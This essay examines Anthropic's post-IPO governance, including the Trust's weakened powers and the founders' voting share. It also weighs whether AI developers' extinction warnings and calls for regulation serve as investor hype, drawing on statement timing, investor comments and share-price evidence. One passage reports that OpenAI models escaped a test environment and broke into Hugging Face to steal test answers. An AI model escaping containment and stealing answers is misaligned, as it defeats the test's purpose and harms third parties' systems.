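The Trust has been less formidable in practice. In October its four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. None is best known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason not to antagonize its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company.

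One of the Trust's four board seats had also been empty since May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, breaks ties on the board. The three directors chosen by the Trust could therefore have lost a vote to Amodei and the other two directors. The Trust could have fixed this by filling the empty seat.

A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change or remove the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under a procedure the company established when it created the Trust. The company's certificate of incorporation doesn't contain this procedure, and in early October loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

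The IPO changed who could use that power. A single share belonging to the co-founders now carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The share keeps those votes however many of their other shares the founders sell or give away, and disappears only if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Employees received a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

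Anthropic's governance arrangement protects its managers from outside investors much better than it protects the public from those managers. Ordinary shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, so they can't vote out a board that delays a profitable model. This lets founders who are committed to safety stay committed without losing control. But if they change their minds, the Trust can stop them only as long as the employees don't take their side.

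Many Anthropic employees joined because of its reputation for safety and might defend the Trust. They also own a large part of the company, so a decision to stop selling a dangerous model could cost them a lot of money. Formal power may not count for much in such a dispute. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within five days, after almost all employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect similar resistance if they removed a popular chief executive, and the people resisting would have the votes to overrule them.

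## Are developers' warnings and calls for regulation aimed at investors?

Warnings about AI can help a company sell shares even if they are sincere. It is much harder to show that developers give them for that purpose. The most alarming statements of 2026 came when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but AI models were also doing alarming things at the time.

### The charge, step by step

By June 2026 critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by describing how dangerous they are, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The charge depends on four claims:

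1. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. A technology that powerful will earn a lot of money.
3. Investors draw these conclusions from the warnings and pay more for the shares.
4. Developers warn more often, or more dramatically, when they have shares to sell.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues for the first two in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks AI companies can justify the capital they are raising only if people believe the technology is powerful enough, and a technology that could cause extinction would be. In his view, the warnings are part of the pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

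The writer Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, or of Hubinger, who backed him up. He thinks they are mistaken because, in his view, a language model has no goals of its own. But the charge of hype doesn't depend on whether they are mistaken, since a true warning can also be good advertising.

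A model's danger is weaker evidence of future revenue than it seems. A model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test is skillful, but customers may wonder whether they could control it. A general warning about AI also makes every developer's products sound powerful, including those of Anthropic's competitors. A company that wanted to promote its shares would do better to warn about its own model, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos in April.

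Accusing a developer of seeking regulatory capture is different from accusing it of hype. Capture requires legislators to pass a law that hurts the company's rivals, while hype can work without any regulation. A company interested only in hype would have little reason to care what a bill said, but one interested only in capture would fight over the details and might prefer investors not to hear about the danger. The two can still support each other. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, points out that anyone who believes Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture will probably want to buy its shares.

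### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that both charges are clearly false, along with a third, that companies talk about extinction to distract people from harms such as plagiarism. He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

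Alexander's evidence about outside experts includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger, and Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

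Worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, but that can't explain why some people gave up so much money. Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to argue that AI companies invented the danger. It is weaker evidence of why a company's managers would publicize the danger at a particular time, because a warning may be advertising even if every expert agrees with it.

We can learn more about the managers themselves from the early record. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long conversation about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate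 with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. He wanted something very similar nine years earlier, so he probably didn't devise the proposal for the IPO.

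But a leader can believe in a danger without being willing to give up profit to reduce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks three kinds of leader are equally likely: those who don't believe AI is dangerous, those who do but wouldn't give up profit for safety, and those who do and would. Suppose also that 5% of the disbelievers, and 50% of each kind of believer, would have warned about AI years before they had anything to sell. An early warning then raises the chance that a leader believes in the danger from 67% to 95%. It raises the chance that the leader would give up profit only from 33% to 48%, because both kinds of believer are equally likely to have given one. Amodei gave up very little by talking about extinction in 2013, whereas slowing down today could cost his company billions of dollars.

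Alexander's claim that a hype campaign would be foolish depends on how investors react. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* treats the possible end of civilization as an awkward risk for lawyers to describe in an offering document. If most investors see it that way too, the warnings are a poor sales pitch, but they may be a good one if investors take danger as a sign of power.

His argument is stronger for calls for regulation than for warnings. A company that only wanted to look powerful could describe the danger and stop there. Asking for the government to have authority to block its products adds a commercial risk and probably doesn't make the products sound much more impressive. The request might make the warning more believable, though, because a company that warned of catastrophe without asking for any action would appear to be boasting.

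### Concern that gives way to business

Karpf's position lies between these two. He believes Amodei means what he says, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way.

The IPO is weak evidence for this. Anthropic could have postponed it and raised the money privately, as Primack notes, so a delay might not have slowed training. OpenAI did postpone its listing, but it is hard to tell from that how much the company cares about safety.

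Karpf's prediction about revisions is more useful because we can check it against later events. The federal bill that leaked in October was weaker than Anthropic's public proposals, as he would have expected. But Anthropic let in outside evaluators, and in November it delayed training its next model by six weeks. If Karpf is right, Anthropic will keep making sacrifices of about this size and refuse much larger ones. The delay doesn't show whether he is right, because a company willing to wait a year for safety would also have accepted six weeks.

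### The timing of the statements

Anthropic's announcement of its confidential filing on 1 June did not mention AI risk. Three days later its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended preserving "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* sets out the order of events. The table adds later statements and shows when each was made relative to 18 November, when Anthropic set its offer price.

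| Date in 2026 | Statement | Time from pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | *When AI Builds Itself* | 167 days before |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by staff at several companies | 113 days before |
| 12 September | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 67 days before |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay on pacing, and the training delay | 12 days after |

The charge of hype fits the June publication best. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code each day as in 2024. These figures help explain why someone might want the option of a slowdown, but they would also be very effective in advertising Claude.

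The timing of the statements is weaker evidence that they were aimed at investors than it appears. Anthropic had finished raising $65 billion from private investors only weeks before the June filing, so almost anything it published in 2026 would have been close to some kind of share sale. If a company spends three-quarters of its time within a few months of a sale, four statements published at random times have about a one-in-three chance of all being close to one.

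Anthropic's demands had also become much stronger. In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing, and in 2025 he asked for a national transparency standard. In 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block models, and then wanted the whole industry to slow down. By the standard suggested by the research on hype, this escalation just before an IPO is a reason for suspicion.

There is an obvious competing explanation, however. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Days later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers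 included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

Google and Meta have been public companies for years, so an IPO can't explain why their staff signed. But the signers were individuals rather than companies, many of them presumably own shares in their employers, and Google was also raising money. The statement was also fairly mild. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to slow down later if they had to, rather than a pause.

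Musk and Altman both supported Amodei's September essay when neither was about to price an IPO. Musk had already taken SpaceX public, and Altman ruled out a 2026 listing at about the same time as he endorsed the essay. They gave up little by supporting it, but their support suggests that a chief executive can find reasons to back a slowdown without an IPO approaching.

Anthropic's conduct after the sale counts somewhat against the charge. Companies that hype themselves often go quiet once they have the money, but Amodei published an essay of more than 4,000 words 11 days after trading began. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" and for blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

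By then the IPO proceeds were fixed, but existing shareholders still had shares to sell. About 303 million shares, worth about $34 billion at the 2 December closing price, were due to become eligible for sale for the first time on 15 December, according to market reports cited in Al Bayan's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). A fair test of whether Anthropic goes quiet must wait until employees and early investors have had time to sell.

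### What investors and lawmakers heard

In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, over 400 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. In *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, contrasted that figure with reports that Anthropic had asked some job applicants whether they could accept its shares falling to zero.

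Karpf describes the $30 trillion as a total addressable market, which is an estimate of what all customers might spend on a kind of product, not a forecast of Anthropic's own sales. The estimate is still extremely optimistic, and within three weeks Amodei was telling the public that the industry had to slow down.

These messages are compatible. A technology that could do most of the world's work could earn trillions of dollars and also be extremely dangerous. Someone who believed either claim would have good reason to believe the other. The charge of hype is therefore hard to refute, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both tell investors that AI is powerful and lawmakers that it is dangerous.

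Anthropic's messages about pace are harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, at the core of the company's business plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei asked lawmakers on 30 November to limit it. A company could honestly hold both positions if it thought it had to keep up with its rivals until a law restrained everyone. Lawmakers who read only the essay might still expect more restraint from Anthropic than it had promised its shareholders.

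If Anthropic thought talking about danger would help sell its shares, it would presumably stress the danger most when speaking to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic instead tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could in its prospectus. The cover page did describe the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, but lawyers would probably have wanted such an unusual arrangement disclosed there whatever the managers thought.

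Some of the warnings could work as advertisements anyway. Anthropic told investors that misaligned models could undermine its work because its models "write a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan) and increasingly do its research. An investor could easily read that as a description of a very useful product.

Other critics had nearly the opposite complaint, that the filing said little about risks to anyone other than investors (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding anything, but lawmakers shouldn't treat the filing as a full account of the dangers.

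### What do investors want?

Investors' remarks leave it unclear whether warnings help to sell shares. Peck (2026) asked several of them for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* in September, just after Coxon and Hubinger had spoken out. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the end of civilization didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought existential risk was, if anything, good for AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought a company would want this attention before a roadshow.

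Singh's argument gives the critics a second way to link danger to revenue, which is that customers buy AI out of fear rather than because its danger makes it seem capable. The investor Paul Kedrosky was less sure, telling Peck that investors were "all over the map" and that some feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about ordinary failures, such as the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

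Analysts who valued Anthropic concentrated on its costs and sales. According to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), the company's private valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, at least five times its recent annual rate, and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimated the margin at about 44% and thought the shares would be worth 70% to 81% less if it fell below 35%, so investors had good reason to ask about costs before asking about the risk of extinction.

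Safety can affect these figures in either direction. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that safety was central to Anthropic's brand and that trust would help it keep business customers. But he advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit what it earned from its best models. He didn't consider regulation much of a hurdle. Primack mentions a more cynical possibility, that a slower pace would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing what it spends on computing.

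So investors may like a reputation for safety but dislike the expense and delay of earning it. If most investors think this way, a company about to sell shares has reason to speak generally about danger and responsibility but avoid promises that would delay a product. General warnings shortly before a share sale would then deserve less weight than specific promises to hold models back.

### The share price after the training delay

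When Amodei announced the training delay on the morning of 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening, according to Nolan. They closed up 15.86%, according to Al Bayan. The rise alone is not enough to conclude that investors reward safety or that the announcement was good marketing.

But the delay wasn't the only news. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumors, and some experts said some of the claims were probably overblown. But investors who believed them may have bought the shares because the company's AI seemed so capable. And more than half of the day's rise came after the market opened, by which time anyone could have read the essay.

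AI shares in general were moving sharply. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 14% on 20 November alone. By then it had lost 47.5% since 6 October, compared with 17.9% for the Nasdaq Composite. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell on the next trading day, even though the Nasdaq 100 was up 5.8%.

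The sector then recovered. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports that in the week to 2 December Anthropic rose 34%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that sell computing power to AI developers, rose 23% and 18%. If those two companies are a fair guide to the sector, about 20 points of Anthropic's gain reflected the sector's recovery. They may not be a fair guide, because a slowdown in training would hurt them more than it would hurt Anthropic.

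On 7 December, a week after the announcement, the shares fell more than 7%. Amodei had again been discussing a slowdown, this time saying that the American industry shouldn't stop unless a verifiable global agreement included China. Al Bayan attributed the fall both to investors' reaction to his remarks and to doubts about AI companies' valuations and costs. The fall makes it harder to credit the rise on 30 November to talk of slowing down, because similar talk didn't help a week later.

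Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have valued safety, expected lower spending, thought a cautious company was less likely to face a government crackdown, or suspected that a model needing so much preparation must be very powerful. Only the last reason would support the charge of hype.

### What a proper event study would need

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share price. They calculate an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's daily return that the market doesn't explain:

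abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the share price usually responds to the market, and a is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of trading before the announcement. Anthropic had traded for only six days before 30 November, and on at least one of them its share price moved in the opposite direction from the market.

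Whether the rise on 30 November was unusual also depends on how much Anthropic's shares ordinarily move. On 3, 4 and 7 December they moved by about 8%, 4% and 7%, so a typical daily move was around 7%. Suppose the market explained 6 points of the rise on 30 November, leaving an abnormal return of about 10%. If Anthropic's abnormal returns usually vary by 7%, a return at least that large, up or down, would occur by chance on about one day in six.

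Studying more announcements would help, because chance movements tend to cancel out. To detect an average effect of 2% with this much noise, researchers would need about 50 announcements, none on a day with other important news. They could get some from Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose shares also trade publicly. But investors may react differently to those companies' announcements, because the companies' reputations depend less on AI safety than Anthropic's does.

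Anthropic also had no public share price in June or September, when its statements could still have raised the IPO's proceeds. Researchers might use prediction markets instead. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lowered its value by about 4% in October. Prices in these markets can be unreliable when few people trade, but they cover the right period.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give investors the same financial figures, randomly add a warning about extinction or a call for regulation to some copies, and ask what each investor would pay for the shares. The answers would show whether such statements raise the price. Learning whether a company's managers made the statements for that reason would require records of their private discussions, like those that revealed how Philip Morris used focus groups to choose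 its arguments for regulation.
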